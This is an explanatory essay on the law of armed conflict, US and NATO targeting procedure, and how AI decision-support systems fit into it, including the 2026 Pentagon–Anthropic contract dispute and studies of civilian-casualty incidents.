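# Military experience with targeting and proportionality as a guide to AI in armed conflict

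## How armed forces decide whether an attack is lawful

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, is the set of rules for how the parties to a war may fight. It applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. Some of its rules protect prisoners and the wounded. Others govern attacks, setting out what a force may strike, how much harm to civilians it may accept in doing so, and what it has to check beforehand. Over several decades, armed forces have developed staff procedures for applying the rules on attacks, with target lists, review boards, approval levels and lawyers on call. They are now adding software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to find and recommend targets.

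People disagree about how far past military experience can guide the use of AI. Some think existing law and targeting practice are enough if forces apply them properly. Others think past mistakes are the most useful part of the record. A third group takes the more radical position that AI changes the judgement itself and that lessons drawn from human staffs transfer badly. All three groups assume the same few rules and the same procedure.

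### The three rules

The fullest modern text of the rules is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The same article prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective.

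Article 52 sets two conditions for attacking buildings and other objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks normally meets the first condition by its nature. A school can meet it if enemy troops move in, and may stop meeting it when they leave. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, gives almost the same example. If there is doubt about whether a school, a house or a place of worship is being used to support the enemy's military action, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

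The definition of a military objective is open to argument in borderline cases. The United States includes objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, as well as those that contribute to the fighting itself, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the treaty definition does not explicitly mention war-sustaining objects.

Proportionality applies once the target has passed the test of distinction. Article 51 prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty does not set a number or ratio for weighing civilian lives against military gain. Three expected civilian deaths might be excessive in an attack on a lone sentry post but not in an attack on the headquarters running an offensive. The rule still applies despite an enemy's misconduct. If the enemy uses civilians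 as human shields, the attacker must still count them as civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the hostilities.

Article 57 then lists the precautions required of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A strike can therefore be proportionate and still unlawful, for instance because a smaller bomb was available and would have been sufficient.

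Additional Protocol I does not bind every state. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These states are still bound by customary international law, which is practice that states generally follow because they regard it as a legal obligation, and which needs no signature. Before the treaty, lawyers derived the duty to take precautions from customary rules and a broad reading of the Hague and Geneva Conventions, as Queguiner recounts in the Red Cross's law review. The diplomats who met between 1974 and 1977 then wrote the precautions down as a list. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accept distinction and proportionality as fundamental principles, and their definition of proportionality follows the treaty's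 closely. In a war between the United States and Iran, therefore, Additional Protocol I would not bind either side as a treaty, but both would be subject to its core requirements through customary law.

### Judging from what the commander knew

Under these rules, the lawfulness of an attack depends on the harm that "may be expected", the advantage the attacker "anticipated", and the status of the target in the circumstances at the time. A court or investigator therefore has to reconstruct the decision as it stood before the weapon was released. Civilian deaths alone, however many, do not prove an attack unlawful, and an attack that kills nobody can still be unlawful if a massacre was the likely result.

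The standard for judging an attack is usually called the "reasonable commander" test. The phrase does not appear in the articles on attacks, but courts and military lawyers have supplied it or similar wording. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test is stricter than asking whether the commander was sincere, but more lenient than judging the attack in hindsight.

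How far an honest mistake excuses a commander depends on the duty to verify. A commander who honestly believed that a building was a barracks has a good defence against the charge of deliberately attacking civilians. But Article 57 also requires the commander, and the planners underneath, to do what they feasibly can to check. If nobody looked at a newer photograph that was on file, the honest belief does not settle the matter. Much of the targeting procedure exists to gather such information before the decision and to record who had it.

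### Orders that are tighter than the law

Within the limits of the law, governments and commanders restrict the use of force further through rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and against whom their troops may use violence. US forces work under standing rules, and a commander can request or grant supplemental measures for a particular mission. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president, the secretary of defence and operational commanders use the rules to regulate force based on policy as well as law.

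Policy restrictions on targets can have little to do with protecting civilians. Mobile phone masts used by the enemy may be a valid target but sit on a restricted list because the attacker's own troops rely on them too. Another entry on the list may permit an attack but rule out cluster munitions. A target close to a neutral country's border may be restricted for diplomatic reasons. A pilot who ignores such a restriction disobeys an order but does not necessarily break the law of war. However, no rule of engagement can make an unlawful attack lawful.

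Rules of engagement complicate the evidence when a force cites a low rate of civilian harm in a campaign, because the low rate may be partly due to temporary orders that were much stricter than the law. A later commander can relax those orders without any change in the law.

### A planned strike on a fixed target

In a hypothetical case, an enemy tank division draws its fuel from a depot on the edge of a town, across the road from a clinic. Staff planning an attack on the depot would follow the targeting cycle, a repeated process that runs from the commander's aims through target selection and attack to assessment of the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the cycle into six phases, some of which can run at the same time.

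In the first phase, the joint force commander, who commands all the services in the operation, sets objectives and priorities and decides who may approve what. In the second, analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system and conclude that this depot matters. They nominate it for development and open an electronic folder for its location, function, images, aim points and legal information. When the folder is good enough, the depot goes on a list of candidate targets.

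Intelligence agencies outside the command, among them the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the CIA, can then check whether the target really is what its folder claims. This check, called vetting, is optional. The commander asks for it when there is a high risk that the staff has mischaracterised the target, or when the target may have both civilian and military uses. Even if the agencies disagree with the folder, the commander remains free to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would overload the agencies and take attention from the riskiest cases. This reasoning is sensible, but under optional vetting, a target that everybody wrongly takes to be plainly military is the kind least likely to get an outside check.

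*Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a newly disclosed 230-page Pentagon manual on developing targets that warns in bold type that a lack of due diligence could, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

A board or similar body then validates every candidate target. It asks whether attacking the depot would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If so, the depot joins the list of validated targets, or the restricted list if there are conditions. A second kind of nomination then puts it forward for attack in a given period. The commanders of the air, land and maritime forces, national agencies, supporting commands and the joint commander's own staff can all make such nominations.

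The clinic should be on the no-strike list, a database of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that a force may not attack without special review. The intelligence staff maintains the list and is supposed to update it continuously. Before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on a listed object, the responsible commander has to analyse the likely damage and ask for the object's removal from the list. Some places are listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed place does not always violate the law. Germany wanted this to be "crystal clear" and entered a reservation on the point in NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine that has since been replaced. It is more dangerous to assume that an unlisted place is unprotected than to assume that every listed place is protected by law, because a clinic missing from the database has the same legal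 protection but triggers no warning on the planner's screen.

In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the depot's weak points. They also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property, including the clinic. If the expected harm is high enough, the decision moves up the chain of command, in some cases to the secretary of defence or the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that neither the decision to strike nor the decision to refer it upwards will rest on numbers alone.

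In the fourth phase, planners present a ranked list of targets, with their reasoning, to the joint force commander or a delegate, who approves, rejects or changes the list. If much time has passed since the targets were validated, the intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns.

Legal advisers, whom US forces call staff judge advocates, work throughout the targeting process rather than in a phase of their own. They help to write the rules of engagement, review both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces to them, and advise when civilians are mixed in with the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want them "immediately available" and consulted at all levels of command, but the commander makes the decision. Their advice also depends on the accuracy of the target folder. If the folder describes a school as a barracks, an adviser can apply the law correctly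 and still advise that attacking it is lawful.

In the fifth phase, the unit that will carry out the attack plans its mission and confirms that the depot is still there, that its mapped location is still correct, and that it is still worth attacking. This is the last practical chance to fulfil the duty to cancel. The sixth phase is assessment, which consists mainly of estimating the battle damage in three steps, each with its own report.

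| Phase of damage assessment | What analysts try to establish | Usual basis | When they report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Whether the weapon hit, and the physical damage | Often a single source, such as video from the aircraft | One to two hours after the information arrives |
| II | Whether the depot can still work, and how long repairs would take | All available intelligence | Four to six hours after the information arrives |
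| III | The effect on the enemy's whole fuel supply | The first two reports and further intelligence | Daily |

Staffs are also supposed to assess and report collateral damage, but the three main questions are all about the enemy's capacity. Where there is no data, analysts usually leave the entry blank or mark it unknown, though they may fill in a prediction based on how the weapon has performed before. Such a prediction helps a planner decide whether to bomb the depot again, but it contains no information about the people in the clinic. Past assessments may therefore be weak evidence that targeting staffs judge civilian harm well, since most of the assessment was meant to measure effects on the enemy.

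### When the target will not wait

When a missile launcher has just left its hangar, the staff has no time to convene a board. US doctrine calls the handling of such cases dynamic targeting, as opposed to deliberate targeting, and divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first three, sensors pick up something suspicious, and operators identify it, locate it exactly and keep it in view. In the fourth, the staff quickly carries out most of the review that the depot received over days or weeks. It validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, checks the no-strike and restricted lists, estimates the collateral damage, chooses a weapon and obtains approval. Forces then carry out the attack and make a first assessment of it.

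The legal rules for a fleeting target are the same as for the depot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also keep the same general standard of diligence, but concede that staffs may know a fleeting target in less detail before they attack it. Staffs must have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, and the people on shift decide how much is enough. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, it can carry out every step from detection to attack by itself, with a much shortened approval, and the whole sequence may take minutes.

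Commanders recover some of the lost time by deciding in advance which kinds of target justify an immediate response and how much risk to civilians they will accept for each. They can also delegate the authority to attack to whoever has the best view. The accepted risk can be considerable. The doctrine gives the example of a major war, in which a commander may accept more danger to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly. In a limited operation, the same concern may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

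Many strikes combine advance preparation with a final check shortly before the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe one in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003, in an account adapted from an article by officers in an artillery magazine. US forces had prioritised the target in advance, studied its movements, and used radio broadcasts and posters to tell civilians to avoid activities in the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. US forces then used imagery to assess collateral damage, after which an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. The account gives eight enemy dead but includes no information on whether anyone looked for civilian casualties. It is a convincing example of how preparation shortens the final check, but weak evidence that the check worked.

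Planned strikes and strikes on fleeting targets tend to go wrong in different ways. The crew watching the launcher has a live view but very little context, while the staff working on the depot has plenty of context, some of which may be months or years old by the day of the attack. Allies have not fully agreed on how to deal with this. In a reservation to the alliance's 2016 doctrine, Italy held that only dynamic targeting always requires forces to positively identify the target during the execution phase. On that view, identification of a planned target can rest on earlier work.

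### Where the software comes in

Armed forces used computers in this process long before the present wave of AI. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged commanders to automate steps of the cycle where possible, and classed such automation as "decision support technology". They also warned against the temptation to rely on it for expertise, using weather data as an example. When a system pulls in the data automatically, the person who receives it may not understand its weaknesses or be able to tell whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and may then base a decision about risk on wrong or expired information. This can happen without AI, and the same concern applies to a target folder.

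The tools now arrive at their output in a different way. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, contrast older programs, which follow fixed rules and always give the same answer to the same input, with newer ones that extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed belongs to the older type, and an officer can redo the calculation by hand. With the newer type, it is often hard to trace how the input led to the output. An AI decision-support system is software of the newer type that analyses data and recommends targets or actions while a person decides. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term with some reluctance, because "support" implies that the software helps the person.

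Such systems can enter nearly every phase of the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sorted the reported and proposed uses by phase. They found the least use in setting a commander's objectives, where AI help was still more an aspiration than a practice, although wargaming software may shape those objectives indirectly. They found reports of the most consequential use in target development, where software compares data about a person's habits with the habits of people already under suspicion and puts forward those who match. Developers have also offered chatbots that help to choose a munition, and some commentators hope that AI will improve collateral damage estimates by mapping critical infrastructure.

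During execution, AI can help locate and follow a target. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. After the attack, AI can help assess the damage. Some products, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, support several of these tasks.

AI-assisted targeting means using AI at any step of the targeting process. The term covers very different tools, and one that sorts satellite images raises smaller questions than one that nominates people as targets. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine Israel's reported use of these tools since October 2023 and object to the habit of treating them all as harmless aids. They argue that the software is now used to identify, select and nominate targets, which are legally significant steps, and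 that it can reduce or even eliminate the human role in them.

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not involve AI (some classifications include landmines), and it operates only in the execution phase. Blanchard and Bruun explain the practical difference by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it.

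That person is an effective safeguard only to the extent that they can challenge what the software shows them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes that harder. The legal question for decision support is therefore how far the people who owe the duties in Article 57 may rely on the software to carry them out, whereas for an autonomous weapon it is whether the user could foresee and control what the weapon would do after activation.

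A single setting can determine whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from cases like this that the category depends as much on how a force configures and commands the equipment as on the equipment itself. By the same reasoning, a staff that approves every recommendation without examining it is formally using decision support, but has stopped doing the work that distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon.

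## The view that existing law and targeting practice should govern AI

People who think existing law and practice are enough argue that armed forces already know how to make lawful decisions with imperfect information, and that an AI recommendation is more information of the same kind. This argument does not require the software to be accurate. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth put the position briefly to the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth said. "AI is not making lethal decisions." He was speaking during the war with Iran, and several sources told Lyngaas that Claude and other AI tools flagged potential targets for commanders in that war. Hegseth's statement and the sources' account can both be true if flagging a target and deciding to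 attack it are separate acts.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has argued for guardrails tuned to military use. The idea is reasonable, since staff preparing a collateral damage estimate have to ask how many people a bomb would kill, a question that a chatbot for the public may sensibly refuse to discuss.

Scholars made this argument well before the present software existed, mostly about autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that such weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the ordinary rules on attacks can govern their use. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a treaty ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) and wanted states to develop standards step by step from the existing law of war. Merel Ekelhof pointed out in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018)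 that many people in the targeting process exercise control over a strike long before anyone releases a weapon.

These arguments apply only partly to decision-support software. A person still approves the attack, which makes the case easier than it is for an autonomous weapon. But the software is used in the early stages of the targeting process, where Ekelhof located much of the human control.

Taken apart, the argument has four premises.

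### The law binds commanders whatever tool they use

Hardly anyone disputes that existing law and targeting practice should govern AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two with five abstentions, that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, find the consensus unsurprising because most of the rules set out duties without mentioning equipment. For example, a force must distinguish civilians from combatants whatever technology it uses.

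Sari and Evans add that people who delegate a task to a machine keep their legal duty. Suppose one program labels an object in a satellite image as a tank, which is a factual determination, and another classes the tank as a military objective, which is a legal one. The officer who acts on the result must ensure that both determinations comply with the law.

But this premise supports little unless the officer can tell what the law requires in the case at hand. Sari and Evans consider it settled that the law applies, but quite uncertain how it applies. They also argue that relying on an output without a basis for trusting it can breach a duty, even if the output turns out to be right. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where in the process a force may use AI.

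### Armed forces know how to turn vague standards into procedure

The main argument for this view is institutional experience. The treaty uses words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and armed forces have had to turn them into procedures that a tired officer can follow, such as the no-strike list, the validation board and the collateral damage estimate. Lawmakers or software engineers who started afresh would probably have to reinvent much of this, and would make mistakes that targeting staffs have already made.

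A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority. If the value is ten and the estimate is twelve, the colonel has to refer the strike to a general. The cut-off determines who decides, but the general still has to judge whether twelve deaths would be excessive.

So the premise also requires that the procedures improve decisions as well as organise them, which is an empirical question. Experience with strikes must also reach the people who buy, test and configure the software.

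Britain is a discouraging example on the second point. Its Ministry of Defence has detailed guidance on responsible military AI, called JSP 936. Sari and Evans counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions in the relevant section and three on legal ones, and found that the passages on assurance do not mention the law. Companies drive much of the development, and they have no obligation to make their products compatible with the law of armed conflict. The ministry could end up with a system that it must either redesign at great expense or use at the risk of breaking the law.

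Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what its legal obligations require of AI and tell industry early. They do not conclude that the armed forces should give up control of the matter. Their proposal refines the view, but it also implies that much of the law has yet to be turned into procedure.

### AI output enters a process built for fallible intelligence

Targeting staffs have always had to work with informers who lie and photographs that are out of date. Gary Corn, who used to advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as a deputy legal counsel, told Lyngaas that AI depends on the quality of its data just as people do. After a mistaken strike, Corn would have investigators ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on any AI system involved. This is the same question they would ask about an informer. (Corn is no admirer of the Pentagon's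 present approach, which he compared to sprinting with scissors. One can think the framework sound and the pace reckless.)

Israeli writers who defend their armed forces' practice describe a process of this kind. They say staff use AI only at the early, intelligence-gathering stage. Proposed targets later go to a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the proposals, and only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The commander must start with the underlying material, such as sensor data, intercepted communications and the times when images were taken, and apply professional judgement to it.

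If staff work this way, several people have to miss a wrong recommendation before it hurts anyone. But the account describes required procedures, and reporting from Gaza disputes how far officers followed them. Even if the software is confined to the early stages, its errors can affect later decisions, because those stages produce the folder on which everybody later relies.

The premise depends above all on whether the later checks are independent of the software. Suppose an informer names a house as a weapons store and a drone separately films men carrying crates into it. The two sources support each other because they could have disagreed. Suppose instead that one program ranked the informer's tip, picked the drone footage out of thousands of hours, and wrote the summary the lawyer reads. The target folder looks just as well supported, but a single error in the program could have affected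 everything in it. A process built for fallible intelligence can handle this only if somebody reviews the footage the program did not pick.

### Responsibility stays with a named person

A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the duty to use an AI tool lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable.

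This view is right about who answers for an attack, and it has practical value. Unlike a program, an officer whose name is on the approval has a reason to ask questions. The view also prevents a government from blaming a supplier for its own strike.

But recording who approved a strike is useful only to the extent that the person could find out what they were approving. Whether it was reasonable to rely on a program depends on how engineers tested it, on what data, and whether anyone told the commander about its weaknesses, so investigators will need records of all this. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues warn in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that the influence of decision-support systems on targeting is difficult to audit afterwards. If they are right, the commander will remain formally responsible, but investigators will find it harder to establish what the commander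 did wrong.

### Directive 3000.09

American officials who hold that the rules already exist can point to a Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. In January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive's 2012 version. It was still in effect in May 2026, and in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days.

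The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that they be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said this vagueness was deliberate because the right level varies with the circumstances (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

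The official who spoke to Lyngaas said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". This description goes further than the directive's text, which provides for the approval of fully autonomous weapons.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles. A weapon needs a new review if engineers change the algorithms, or commanders change the intended targets, so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

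There may be little experience behind this policy, although it looks like institutional experience written down. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that senior officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and that nobody appeared ever to have used the review.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, need no senior review. The limits of this category are sometimes unclear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the swarm is still attacking the group that the operator selected if it now searches for the tanks one by one.

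The directive expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Its rules on testing and senior review therefore do not cover a program on a headquarters server that only recommends houses to attack. If a manufacturer built the same image-recognition model into an armed drone, the directive would apply to it as part of the weapon. This is a strange place to draw the line if the concern is mistaken targets, since the program on the server may influence far more strikes.

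The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader. Under them, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and understand the technology well enough for their role. But the principles do not themselves create a board that must approve a targeting program before staff use it.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies, and Directive 3000.09 gives the Pentagon's general counsel a role in reviewing autonomous weapons.

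Whether the duty extends to software that recommends targets depends on how one reads "means or method". On a narrow reading, a program that ranks targets is more like a map than a weapon, because it injures nobody by itself. On a broader reading, the phrase includes the way a force chooses whom to attack. The broader reading seems better for software that nominates targets, because the review is meant to catch unlawful uses before they happen. It seems less plausible for a program that only stores photographs. Dorsey and colleagues call for robust Article 36 reviews "adapted for" autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems, which suggests that they consider the customary review inadequate.

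Even for a state that accepts the broader reading, a targeting program is harder to review than a poison gas, which reviewers can find unlawful by examining the gas alone. The same program may be lawful in a headquarters where analysts check every nomination and unlawful in one where they check none, so reviewers would have to examine the staff procedure together with the software. They would also have to repeat the review when the supplier updates the model. The directive's rule on substantially changed algorithms is a precedent for such repeat reviews, but it covers only autonomous weapons.

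### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In early 2026 the argument from experience became a public dispute during a contract negotiation between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In February Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on a number of the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term.

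The two sides were closer on substance than the quarrel suggests. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he rejected the supplier's authority, writing that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as quoted in AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). Two days earlier, after the meeting between Hegseth and Amodei, Anthropic had said it wanted to keep supporting national security in line with what its models could "reliably and responsibly do".

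Each side was appealing to expertise that the other lacks. Officers and their lawyers know the operation, the enemy and the law, while the developer knows how the model behaves and where it fails. The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander cannot plan an operation around a tool whose maker may object halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, describes this as the operational uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The best argument for Anthropic is that a use can be lawful in principle and still be beyond what the model does dependably, and that the company is well placed to know this. It can warn against such a use without claiming authority over the law, just as a car maker can warn against towing with a certain model.

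Anthropic refused on 26 February. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and began removing Claude from its systems. Within hours of the first announcement, the rival developer OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. The courts have so far reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reports her finding that the government had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" and could give no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. On 25 September the federal appeals court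 in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

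Neither court had to decide whether officers or developers know better where the limits on military AI belong, but some of the judges' reasoning bears on the question. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority focused on how unpredictable AI is. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The remark helped the Pentagon, which could present distrust of the model and its supplier as a reason to exclude both. But it is hard to reconcile with the third premise, that a targeting staff can treat AI output like any other intelligence. Changing the supplier would address the distrust of Anthropic, but the replacement model would still be unpredictable.

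The government has meanwhile made its position general policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and allows exceptions of at most a year.

Anthropic's terms would have done little to restrict software that recommends targets. Dorsey and colleagues call the company's two limits quite minimal and observe that they might still permit targeting systems that are not fully autonomous. The company and the Pentagon did not publicly disagree about software that nominates targets for a person to approve.

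### How much "lawful" settles

The law leaves proportionality to the commander's judgment, so a clause permitting "any lawful use" does not set a firm limit. Given the same estimate of civilian deaths and the same expected advantage, one careful commander may attack and another may decline without either breaking the law. The clause therefore permits whatever the user reasonably judges to be lawful, and in practice the user is also the first to decide what is reasonable. Dorsey and colleagues ask who gets to interpret the law when a military and a company read it differently, and they are particularly worried about how the present US administration understands its international obligations.

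Defenders of existing practice can reply that the law is open-ended on purpose. Sari and Evans acknowledge that this openness causes uncertainty, but explain it as a response to how confused and changeable war is. A treaty that specified exactly how long before an attack a force must warn civilians would be wrong in most of the cases it covered. Somebody has to judge, and an officer with training, a legal adviser and personal liability has a better claim to do so than a supplier who cannot see the battlefield. A requirement to act lawfully still rules out deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks made without feasible checks. Where it leaves too much room, commanders can issue tighter rules of engagement.

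This reply is strong against a company that wants to decide such questions by contract. It is weaker against people who want governments to adopt firmer rules, because a government can loosen its own rules of engagement during a war, when the pressure to do so is greatest. The reply also depends on experienced officers weighing the same facts in roughly the same way. If their answers vary widely, leaving decisions to trained judgement will permit much more than it appears to.

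## The view that past errors are the most useful lesson

A commander who knows the law well can still bomb a hospital, honestly believing it is an enemy headquarters. Some people think such mistakes are a better guide to AI than the rules are, because armed forces have studied many of them and know a good deal about how they happen. On this view, AI will make the old mistakes happen faster in a force that has dropped those findings, but a force that has built them into its targeting can probably add AI without great danger.

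The law professor Rebecca Crootof made a similar argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), a few weeks after the strike on the school in Minab. She thinks the decision process matters more than whether AI helped choose the target. AI depends on the data people give it, and people who expect to see an enemy will interpret ambiguous output as showing one, now across many more targets. She does not think keeping a human in the loop solves this, because people defer to machines and misread confusing screens. She also does not expect many suppliers to hold back as Anthropic did, because they usually gain by overselling and the government indemnifies them against product liability. She therefore places the responsibility on the armed forces, which she thinks already have the tools they need but lack the commitment to use them.

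Defenders of existing practice also appeal to experience, by which they mean the procedures, while Crootof means the record of how those procedures failed. For example, when US troops trained for Afghanistan before 2009, a legal adviser often dealt with civilian casualties by briefing them on the law and the rules of engagement. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which the analyst Larry Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff, calls these briefings legally sufficient but notes that some forces found them inadequate for a mission that required much more of them than the law did.

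### What the incident studies found

Lewis did much of this work at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that runs a federally funded centre for the US Navy. In 2009, during the war in Afghanistan, CNA led a military team that examined civilian casualty incidents there, combining operational records with press reports and information from civil society groups. The international force had begun to log incidents only the year before, mainly to answer outside allegations. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) write in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that CNA has since analysed about 2,000 incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

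In about half of the cases in which forces in Afghanistan killed civilians, they had mistaken the civilians for the enemy. Their commanders had assumed that the civilians killed were people near a real enemy target. A smaller or more accurate bomb protects people near a real target, but not a farmer whom the crew has mistaken for someone planting a bomb. Some misidentifications arose from how people looked or behaved. Others were misassociations, in which forces linked correct information about an enemy to the wrong person, car or building.

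Even when the target was genuine, most of the harm that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed came from things the attackers had not anticipated, such as a family sheltering in a building or someone walking into the area in the last seconds. Weighing expected deaths against military advantage more carefully would have prevented little of this harm, because the estimates did not include the people who died. That makes it harder to treat proportionality as the central issue.

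The analysis led to new orders on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year and continued to fall. In January 2011 the rates for several types of operation worsened. CNA alerted the headquarters, which changed its operations, and the rates came down again. Lewis's 2013 paper found that missions did not appear to suffer and that the force's own casualties did not increase. Crootof cites a stronger result, that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often, but she gives no figures.

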